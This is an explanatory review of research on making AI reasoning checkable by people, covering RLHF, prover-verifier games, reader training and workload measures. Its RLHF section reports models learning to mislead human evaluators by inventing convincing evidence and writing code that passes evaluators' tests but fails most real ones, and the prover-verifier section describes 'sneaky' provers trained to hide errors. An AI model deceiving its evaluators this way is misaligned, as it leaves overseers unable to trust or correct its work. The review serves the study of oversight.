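Summaries suit users who need to know roughly what an AI did, such as which data or method it used. They are a poor basis for approving an argument because they leave out steps. The full text is also better for looking for signs of improper influence, such as the stolen answer keys in Young's study. A program can search thousands of words for such signs and pass suspicious passages to a person.

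Plans and subproblems may be more useful before the model does the work than afterwards. A manager can look at three questions about a floor and notice that none of them covers the space under the bath, an omission that is easier to fix before the calculations begin. Lim and colleagues tested only finished solutions, so their results are not evidence against this use.

Self-contained steps could help when several people share the checking. A pharmacist asked to confirm one dose in a long treatment plan could do so without reading the rest if that step included the patient's weight and the other relevant facts. Schröppel's participants each checked whole solutions alone, so they had to read all the repetition without this benefit. Someone would still have to check that the separately approved steps fit together.

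## Training models to write reasoning that people can check

A better display can make a solution easier to check without changing its wording or steps. Developers can also change the wording and steps by training the model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely. What developers choose to reward therefore affects how hard the model's reasoning is to check.

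### Rewarding human approval

A common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), bases the reward on people's ratings. People rate a sample of outputs, and developers train a separate *reward model* to predict the ratings. The reward model then scores outputs during training, because paying people to rate every output would cost too much.

Developers want correct answers, but the reward depends on what raters believe is correct. If raters accept a convincing wrong answer as readily as a right one, both get the same reward. On problems a model cannot yet solve, becoming more convincing may be the easiest way to get more reward.

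In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage, along with its argument for that answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 16 minutes to read. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers did not tell people which outputs came from the model before RLHF and which came from the model after it.

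| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

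The increases that the paper's abstract gives as 24.1% and 18.3% are in percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted 59% more of the wrong answers in the first reading experiment and 62% more of the wrong programs. The models hardly became more accurate. People did not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

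After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often, which removed a clue readers had relied on. The programs also became harder to follow. One passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for that problem passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made the error easy to find.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, describes serious problems in how Wen and colleagues trained the reading models. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, which left too little text to answer roughly 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could judge only how persuasive an argument sounded.

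Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading experiments, this time with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step prompting. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned more reward while becoming less accurate. When they removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain that pattern, and the newer model or the prompting must have mattered too.

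Wen and colleagues defend their method in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that many developers cut long texts, and that real raters often have no time to check a long source.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human test, so the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from these particular models after RLHF still stands. But the original experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critics accept that the danger is real and say it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. A company that trains a model on its own reviewers' approvals should at least make sure the reviewers have seen the evidence behind each answer and had time to use it.

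### Rewarding only the final answer

When developers know the answers to the training problems, they can reward correct final answers without using raters. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however convincing it is. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on grade-school mathematics. It became much more accurate but began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, though it still reached the right answers.

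More recent models sometimes write unreadable passages too. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces part of a trace from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which "Ear illusions" appears on its own line shortly before a plan for some code. The paper also cites Jose (2025), who found that removing such passages makes models considerably less accurate, so the text apparently helps the model even when people can't understand it.

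To find out when this happens, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, the collection that includes the bathroom problem. They either rewarded correct answers or had the models imitate worked solutions. They then gave other small models part of each trace, without the problem, and had them guess the answer it was leading to.

For the Llama and Gemma models, traces were harder to follow after training on rewards than after imitation. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them. Sullivan and Koller conclude that unusual language develops when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems, which is also when developers most need training on rewards. The explanation is plausible, but the study used three small models and did not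 test the traces on human readers.

Giving a model examples of good reasoning before reward training may help it write reasoning that people can check. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on rewards alone stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. Versions that were first trained on examples kept writing coherent reasoning, although it became shorter with one training method. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on examples made reasoning more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations.

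### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to reward reasoning for being easy to check. They used a *prover-verifier game*, in which a strong model, the *prover*, writes solutions and a weaker model, the *verifier*, estimates whether each one is correct. The prover plays either a helpful role or a deceptive, "sneaky" one, depending on its instructions.

The aim is *checkability*. Let *x* be a problem, *z* a solution, and *v*(*x*, *z*) the verifier's verdict, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A helpful prover's reasoning is checkable if it meets two conditions:

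- *Completeness*: for every problem *x*, the helpful prover's solution *z* is correct and *v*(*x*, *z*) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every problem *x* and every sneaky prover of the same type, if the sneaky prover's solution *z* is wrong, then *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0.

A useful check needs both completeness and soundness, because a verifier that accepted everything would be complete if the helpful prover were always right, and one that rejected everything would be sound. Real models can only come close to satisfying both. In this definition, "correct" refers only to the final answer, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number can still meet it.

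Each round of training has four steps:

1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong.
2. The researchers train the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. They train the prover to earn high scores from the verifier, with right answers in the helpful role and wrong answers in the sneaky role.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and begin again with fresh copies of both models.

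Suppose the verifier scores a solution to the bathroom problem 0.8 above the average for the prover's attempts. In the helpful role, the prover's reward is 0.8 if the answer is 50 and −0.8 if it is 60. In the sneaky role, these rewards are reversed. A solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1 whatever its answer, so the prover has to be convincing in both roles.

The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution calculated 5 × 9 as 36. A later one made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and correctly calculated 5 × 15 = 75. The later mistake is a misreading of the problem, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss it.

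The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. In the main experiment, the prover's original training had used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's. Training became unstable at a ratio of 10,000. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that these limits are real but cannot rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the problems.

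### Whether the training helped people

The verifier in these games stands in for a human reader, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested the solutions on people. They asked 75 contractors to judge each solution within 45 seconds, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

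People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, they judged them as well as they had the original model's solutions, although the trained model solved many more problems. Training on correct answers alone had the opposite effect. Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracy rates only in graphs, but OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging such solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

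The time limit may explain part of that difference. An average reader reads about 180 words in 45 seconds, and solutions from the model trained only on correct answers had grown longer, so some people probably had to guess before they reached the end. The test is good evidence that the game made solutions quicker to check, but it does not show that people with plenty of time would find more mistakes.

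There is much less evidence about whether people can avoid being fooled by the sneaky solutions. In a pilot study, ten people had one minute to judge each solution, and they judged the sneaky ones less accurately in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues consider the pilot potentially flawed because people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. If the decline is real, the game trains the same model to explain more clearly and, under different instructions, to deceive people more effectively.

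### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover was less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss they call a *legibility tax*. OpenAI says that training with the prover-verifier game achieved half of the improvement that came from rewarding correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the model rewarded only for correctness in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

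Developers have seen a similar trade-off outside these games. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on rewards alone, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. When the developers penalized this, the traces became more readable but the model performed worse.

The most accurate models do not always write the most helpful traces. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito gave weaker models the beginning of a trace and had them finish the problem. Among 12 freely downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate, at 81%, but its traces ranked 11th for helping weaker models reach the right answer. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces ranked first but were among the longest. It was also one of the more accurate models, at 70%.

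A short, tidy trace can leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores *legibility* (how well a person can follow the text) separately from *coverage* (whether the text contains all the reasoning behind the answer). Training that rewards only brevity could raise legibility while lowering coverage.

Sullivan and Koller argue that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They prove that loosening any limit on how far a model drifts from human language allows a higher reward. But their measure of drift includes answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes get the bathroom problem wrong, so a model that wrote just as people do but almost never gave a wrong answer would count as having drifted far.

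They reply that human-like reasoning would be wrong on problems people cannot solve, so a model that gets them right must reason differently. But it could still do so in clear language, as a mathematician does when writing a new proof, so the theorem does not establish that accurate models have to become unreadable.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

To avoid the loss, Kirchner and colleagues suggested in 2024 that one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. They also worried that training the original reasoning to look good could teach a model to hide its intentions, and using a separate model for the rewrite would avoid that risk.

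Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a *solver* only to get correct answers, then left it unchanged. They trained a *translator* to turn its solutions into convincing explanations with the same final answers. A sneaky translator tried to make wrong answers convincing to a small verifier. On 1,024 test problems, 57.0% of the solver's answers and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. Their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3% accuracy, which they say may be partly because the prover could not reason privately before writing its solution.

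The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found its explanations easier to check. The training also does not guarantee that an explanation reflects the solver's reasoning. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which was true of 99.8% of translations. They instruct the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward does not measure whether it does.

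Their example shows how much this can miss. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver correctly calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and 126 + 42 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator states the 42 and the 126, then gives 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but answers 126. Someone following the written steps could easily find the wrong answer more natural, since 126 is the last number calculated.

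The translator also has to present the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of its answers in this experiment. The training penalises especially convincing explanations of wrong answers, but in use the translator has no labels showing which answers are wrong. It could hide a contradiction that would have alerted a reader of the original.

Developers could test a translator by changing a step in the solver's solution while leaving the final answer alone. If the translation stays the same, the translator is probably writing its own argument for the answer. That may be acceptable if the reader checks the whole translation and only needs a sound argument. It is a problem if the reader has to correct the solver, because a fault in the translation may not be in the original. In the library example, the solver did add the two numbers, so a reader who blamed the solver for the missing step would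 be wrong.

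## Preparing readers with methods from teaching

Organisations that check AI reasoning can train the people who read it, even though most cannot retrain the model. Researchers have run few experiments on such training. They have done far more research on how students learn from step-by-step solutions, and some of it applies to checkers.

### Learning from worked solutions

A *worked example* is a problem shown with its full solution. In 1985, Sweller and Cooper compared algebra students who studied worked examples with students who solved problems themselves. According to the researcher Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, after equal study time, the students who had studied examples solved similar problems in about half the time and made a fifth as many errors. They had no such advantage on problems with a different structure.

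According to cognitive load theory, worked examples help because beginners who solve a problem alone have to search for the next move, which leaves less working memory for learning the method. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments in which students using a computer tutor learned more efficiently when the tutor included worked examples. This counts against critics' suggestion that examples looked good only because the students without them had no other help.

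This leads to the prediction that people who are new to floor-area problems should check an AI's solutions better if they first study several correct ones. The benefit should mostly disappear when the AI moves on to a different kind of problem.

Two other effects concern how a solution is presented. *Split attention* is the extra load on a reader who has to combine information from separate places, such as a geometry solution and its diagram. *Redundancy* is the extra load from information the reader does not need. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a newsletter's summary of a research review, points out that information a beginner needs may be redundant for someone who knows more. This resolves the apparent contradiction between putting everything together to avoid split attention and leaving things out to avoid redundancy.

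The best-known example comes from experiments by Slava Kalyuga and colleagues with electrical trainees. Inexperienced trainees learned better from circuit diagrams with explanations written into them, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone. This is the *expertise reversal effect*, in which help that benefits beginners hinders people who know more.

A recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, students with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support than with little, by about half a standard deviation. This means the average student with more support did better than about 69% of those with less. Students with more prior knowledge learned more when they had less support.

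The split-attention effect predicts that readers will find more errors if the facts of the question appear beside the steps that use them. The redundancy effect predicts that repeating those facts in every step will slow readers who already remember them. If expertise reversal also applies, a fully spelled-out solution should help new checkers but hinder experienced ones.

"Experienced" here means having knowledge of a specific task, not professional standing. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that this research uses "expertise" in the same sense. A doctor with 20 years of practice may be a beginner at checking the statistics of a drug trial.

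### Explaining each line to oneself

Students also get different amounts out of the same text. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues had students read about mechanics and then solve problems. The more successful students solved 82% of the problems on average, compared with 46% for the less successful ones. The more successful students had also explained more of the text to themselves. That alone doesn't show that explaining caused the success, since better students may simply explain more.

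Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, tested whether teaching people to do this would help them read proofs. They randomly divided 76 mathematics undergraduates into two groups. One group spent about 20 minutes on slides that taught *self-explanation*. After each line of a proof, students were to ask themselves:

- Do I understand the ideas in this line?
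- Do I understand why the author has used them here?
- How do they connect with earlier lines, or with things I already know?
- Does my explanation answer the questions I have?

The slides warned against two habits that feel similar. *Paraphrasing* repeats a line in other words, and *monitoring* only comments on one's own understanding. For example, a proof may use 314 and 100 to show that 3.14 is a ratio of two whole numbers. A student who remarks "OK, I understand" is only monitoring, which adds nothing to the explanation. Noticing that 628 and 200 would also work shows that the student understands the proof needs only one pair of whole numbers whose ratio is 3.14.

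The other group read about the history of right-angled triangles and answered questions on it. Both groups then studied a new proof, commented aloud on each line, and took a comprehension test with the proof in front of them. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 and the others 14.2, so the average trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained ones. Trained students also gave about twice as many genuine explanations (11.5 against 5.8).

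In a second experiment, with eye-tracking data from 28 students, trained students moved their eyes between lines more often, as mathematicians do. This is encouraging because in Panse and colleagues' study, telling people to judge a proof barely changed how they read it. Training seems to work better when it gives readers something specific to do at each line.

The third experiment took place in ordinary lectures with 107 students. Fifteen minutes with a training booklet gave students an advantage of 0.41 standard deviations on a proof they read straight afterwards and 0.35 on another proof 20 days later. These gains are smaller than those in the laboratory but closer to what an employer could expect from a short course.

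Here is how a reader might explain the faulty bathroom solution, which takes half of 20 to be 12:

1. *Each tile measures 0.5 feet.* "The question wants square feet but gives the tiles in inches, so the solution has to convert. Six inches is half of twelve."
2. *The width is 10 × 0.5 = 5 feet.* "The question has 10 tiles along the width, and each is half a foot. This assumes there are no gaps between them."
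3. *The length is 20 × 0.5 = 12 feet.* "This is the same method with 20 tiles. Twice as many tiles should be twice as long as the width, and twice 5 is 10. So the 12 is wrong."
4. *The area equals the width times the length.* "The floor is a rectangle, so this is the right rule."
5. *5 × 12 = 60.* "The multiplication is correct, but the 12 comes from step 3. With 10 instead, the area is 50."

The reader found the error by connecting step 3 to step 2. Paraphrasing step 3 as "the floor is 12 feet long" would not have revealed it.

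But Hodds and colleagues measured comprehension of proofs that were meant to be correct, and did not test whether trained readers catch more errors. One of the proofs in the paper's appendix has "4a" where it should have "4j", and the researchers do not report whether any student noticed.

Some of their results could be a warning for checkers. Trained students made fewer remarks such as "How is this true?" That is a good sign when a proof is correct, but a checker reading a faulty solution needs to ask that question. The training also had no detectable effect on how often students gave false explanations. A reader keen to explain every line could invent a reason for a bad one, for instance that grout between the tiles accounts for the extra two feet. A version of the training for checkers should therefore teach readers to treat a line they cannot justify as a possible error, and to mark any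 reason they had to supply themselves.

### Studying mistakes on purpose

Some teachers give students solutions that contain deliberate mistakes. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that such examples can improve students' understanding of concepts. The benefits are greatest when students also see correct examples and have to explain the mistakes.

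In 2007, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl found that a mix of correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems helped students with good prior knowledge to solve new kinds of problems. Students with little prior knowledge did better when they saw only correct solutions, presumably because they didn't yet know the right method and so couldn't compare the wrong one with it.

Dickey and colleagues tried something similar with 220 students on a university algorithms course. For three homework assignments, half of the students solved a hard problem while the other half graded a solution from ChatGPT and explained its faults. The groups then swapped tasks for three more assignments. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong.

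Students scored about 6.0 out of 10 for their grading in the first half of the course and 6.7 in the second. They had up to two weeks for each assignment. Grading solutions prepared students for the exams about as well as solving problems did. The two groups' average marks differed by about one point in both the midterm and the final.

The exams tested whether students could solve problems, so they don't show whether people get better at grading with practice. The rise from 6.0 to 6.7 doesn't show this either, because a different group did the grading in the second half, on different topics. Since the AI's solutions were almost always wrong, students also had little practice in recognising a correct one.

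### How many errors learners catch

Students who use AI tutors have to learn from explanations and watch for mistakes at the same time. Tiffany Li and her collaborators studied this in *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* (2025). They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and a search engine, and they were offered a small bonus for reporting problems with a button under every response.

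Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). People who encountered errors answered 25–30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60–66% for people whose chatbot made none. Some participants checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which does not work for someone who knows little about the subject. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better.

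Engineering students did far better in a different task. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), 38 students judged four short solutions to physics problems by GPT-5.1, two of which were wrong. They rejected the wrong solutions 92.1% of the time and the correct ones 21.1% of the time, but 12 of the 16 mistaken rejections came from a single question about electricity and magnetism.

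| Readers | Task | Errors caught | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 learners (Stevens News) | Learn statistics with a chatbot and report its mistakes | About 15% | Not given |
| 38 engineering students (Deutsch and Oca) | Judge four short physics solutions | 92.1% | 21.1% |

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The engineering students had to give a verdict on every solution, whereas the statistics learners had to interrupt their work to report a problem. Some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them. The engineering students had also taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. People who manage checkers probably should not ask them to look for mistakes while they are learning the subject or using the answer for something else.

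Experts can miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Judging a lesson is less clear-cut than solving a physics problem, so these rates may not apply to calculations. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees detected false statements by AI with 55% accuracy, and with 44.2% accuracy in complex cases.

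Results are more encouraging for easy material. In *When the robotic maths tutor is wrong*, 77 primary school pupils worked with a robot that used ChatGPT, and most could tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Changing a chatbot tutor's style may help a little. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners detected more logical errors when the chatbot wrote less. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

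### From learning to checking

A teacher normally chooses a textbook solution because it is correct, so students can safely trust it. A checker may be reading a faulty solution and has to stay suspicious. The teacher judges the solution by what students can later do without it, whereas the checker's employer cares about how many errors the checker catches and how much good work they reject, not what they learn.

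One kind of success can occur without the other. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners either no feedback on maths problems or AI-written feedback that was always right, always wrong or wrong half the time. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than those who got none. The researchers suspect that these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result. If so, a test of learning would have made entirely wrong explanations look useful. In Dickey and colleagues' course, students could diagnose many faults without doing any better in the exams.

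Students and checkers have the same working memory limits, so findings about searching for information should carry over best from teaching to checking. Findings that depend on readers trusting the text are less certain to carry over.

| Finding from teaching | Does it apply to checking? | Test on AI reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct worked examples help beginners | Probably, as preparation for checking the same kind of problem | Apparently none |
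| Separating related information adds load | Probably, because a checker also has to match facts to steps | Zhou and colleagues' displays beat plain text, but they combined several changes |
| Unnecessary information adds load | Partly, because repetition takes time but can reveal a contradiction | Schröppel's longer format brought no detectable gain in accuracy |
| People with more knowledge need less help | Doubtful | Apparently none |
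| Self-explanation improves comprehension | Yes for comprehension, unknown for catching errors | Apparently none |
| Faulty examples improve understanding | Probably, because studying them resembles checking | Dickey and colleagues used AI solutions but measured exam results |

It is doubtful that expertise reversal applies to checking, because a step that a learner doesn't need may still be important for finding errors. An expert can work out the length of the floor without reading "20 × 0.5". But if a solution says only that the length is 12 feet, the expert has to go back to the question to find a mistake that would be easy to see with the calculation on the page. Experienced readers may prefer short solutions and still find more errors in full ones. A team could test this by giving both versions to beginners and experts and counting the errors each group finds.

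Schröppel's self-contained steps repeat premises, and this redundancy may hinder readers who already remember them. But if a model copies a premise wrongly, the repetition gives readers two versions to compare. Neither cognitive load theory nor Schröppel's small test shows which effect matters more.

### Choosing and training readers

**Subject knowledge** is the best-supported basis for choosing readers. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, learners who knew more were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. In Inglis and Alcock's study, mathematicians were far better than students at rejecting flawed proofs. Because the relevant knowledge is so specific, a job title is a weak guide to who has it. A better test is to have candidates solve a few problems of the kind they will check, then judge some solutions with known errors.

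Experience with AI is not a good substitute. Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more often judged its solutions less accurately (a correlation of −0.36). In Li's statistics study, however, people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Deutsch and Oca also found that students who were more confident about detecting AI mistakes tended to do worse, although that result could be due to chance. So there is little reason to choose people to check AI explanations because they are keen AI users or say they are good at finding its mistakes.

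**Practice with known errors** should come after readers know the correct method, so beginners should start with a few correct worked solutions. The practice set can then mix solutions that contain arithmetic slips, misread questions, missing steps or contradictions with plenty of correct ones, so that readers don't learn to expect an error every time. Readers should judge whether each solution is correct and identify any faulty step before they see the answer.

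Self-explanation can be part of this practice. Loughborough University has a self-study booklet for mathematics students that takes around 20 minutes, and an organisation could write a similar one with examples from its own work. But readers rarely have time to explain every line of a long trace, so the method makes more sense for short solutions and for the steps that a long argument depends on most.

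**Feedback** matters because people can otherwise keep practising a bad rule. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested this on a related task, choosing which of two texts AI had written. People who were told after each choice whether they were right chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who were not told. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they kept using a mistaken strategy. Levy and colleagues' readers may have done the same with Qwen3's traces. Feedback on checking should identify the faulty step and explain why it is wrong, since a reader can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason.

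A first course could take about an hour, with 20 minutes of self-explanation training and about 40 minutes of practice. Zhou and colleagues' readers took about a minute over each solution, so 40 minutes would allow 20 practice solutions with a minute of feedback on each. Nobody has tested this combination on AI reasoning, so an organisation should compare its trained readers' results on new solutions with those of untrained colleagues.

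Trainers can also tell readers where a particular model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) offer two measures for choosing which patterns of failure to teach. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fit a pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it. Suppose a model gets 50 problems wrong on a test. If 60 of the test's problems involve converting units and the model gets 20 of those wrong, that pattern has a coverage of 40% (20 ÷ 50) and an error ratio of 0.5 (20 ÷ 40). Stringham and colleagues treated an error ratio of 0.5 as high enough to make a pattern worth teaching.

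They then taught 20 people about a model's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 of them became better at predicting when it would fail. There was no untrained group, and people answered the same questions before and after, so some of the gain could come from practice. The training also made predictions worse on some subjects. For questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit. Knowing that an answer is likely to be wrong also doesn't give a person the knowledge to correct it, and an earlier study using the same descriptions found that people did not answer more questions correctly with the AI's help after such training.

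Lists of weaknesses also go out of date. Stringham and colleagues described the weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model whose mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models. When an organisation changes models, it should collect new errors for both the list and the practice set. Otherwise, its readers will be watching for mistakes that the new model no longer makes.

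## Measuring understanding, error-finding and mental effort

A team that trains readers or changes how explanations are displayed needs to find out whether people now check them better. It can measure what readers understand, which errors they find and how hard they have to work. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Some popular measures mostly record how people feel about the text.

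### Testing understanding

The most direct test of comprehension is to ask questions about how the steps fit together. For the bathroom solution, one such question is which steps would change if the tiles were 9 inches long. The answer is steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a reader can only work this out by knowing which steps depend on the size of a tile. "How wide is the floor?" is a poor question because anyone can copy the answer from step 2. Someone could answer the tile question correctly without noticing that half of 20 is not 12, so comprehension questions can't replace a test of error-finding.

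Other researchers ask people to predict what the AI will decide. This suits someone who needs to know how a model will behave, such as a manager who wants to use it to screen a thousand applicants. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues call this a proxy task in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They point out that people can't make the prediction without studying the explanation, whereas people making a real decision may ignore it.

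Error localization, or finding the step that is wrong, is closest to a checker's actual work, and it is hard to do well by luck. A random guess is right 20% of the time among five steps and 1% of the time among 100. The team has to settle the scoring rules in advance, though. Someone who objects to step 5 of the faulty bathroom solution has noticed that 60 is wrong but has blamed the wrong step. A missing step has no number, so readers need to know whether to name the step before the gap or the one after it.

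### Measuring mental effort

The most common measure of mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six aspects of it from 0 to 100. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports its use in nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, a large meeting on human-computer interaction.

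| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, as people remember them | An average of the six can hide changes in opposite directions |
| A single effort rating | How hard a solution felt, while the memory is fresh | People use the scale differently, and may feel little effort because they made little |
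| Response time | How long a person spent on a solution | Careful checking, slow reading and a phone call all look the same |
| A second task at the same time, such as pressing a key at each tone | How much mental capacity the main task leaves over | The second task adds load of its own |
| Pupil size | Effort from moment to moment, since pupils widen as people think harder | Pupils also respond to light |
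| Eye movements | Where people look for a long time, search or reread | Rereading can mean confusion or careful checking |

*RTMS* (2026), which describes a tool for students learning to debug programs, considers self-reports too biased and too late to support people during a task. It treats second tasks as precise but impractical, and favours eye-tracking. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) also values eye-tracking because it can pick up responses that a questionnaire misses. But Kuo and colleagues report that researchers disagree about which physical signals are most reliable.

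Eye movements are especially hard to interpret when people are checking an argument. More movement usually suggests more searching and rereading, which can accompany good checking as well as difficulty. In Inglis and Alcock's study, mathematicians moved their eyes between lines more than students did, and they were much better at rejecting flawed proofs.

Zhou and colleagues used response time, which is easy to record, as a proxy for mental effort. But times varied far more within each group (standard deviations of about 36 to 41 seconds) than between formats. The researchers also report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error localization and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

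Effort also needs to be measured separately from accuracy. People can make the same number of errors with two displays because they work harder with the worse one, and they may not be able to sustain that effort all day.

### Two studies that disagree about workload

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* that raw reasoning traces were far more demanding than simpler explanations. Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between full traces, summaries and answers alone.

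The questions in the first study were easy. A typical one from the collection it used lists ten facts about Morus Hasratyan, including that he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The task is to name his other employer while he was at the university, which was the museum.

The researchers showed each of four groups of 25 people a different kind of explanation. The first group saw raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, the second saw summaries of those traces, and the third saw after-the-fact explanations. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the summaries and the after-the-fact explanations. The fourth group saw short solutions from a simple program, which named the type of overlap in time and quoted the relevant fact. Everyone read five questions with answers and explanations, rated each explanation, and rated the workload once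 at the end.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Raw trace | Summary | After-the-fact explanation | Program-written solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

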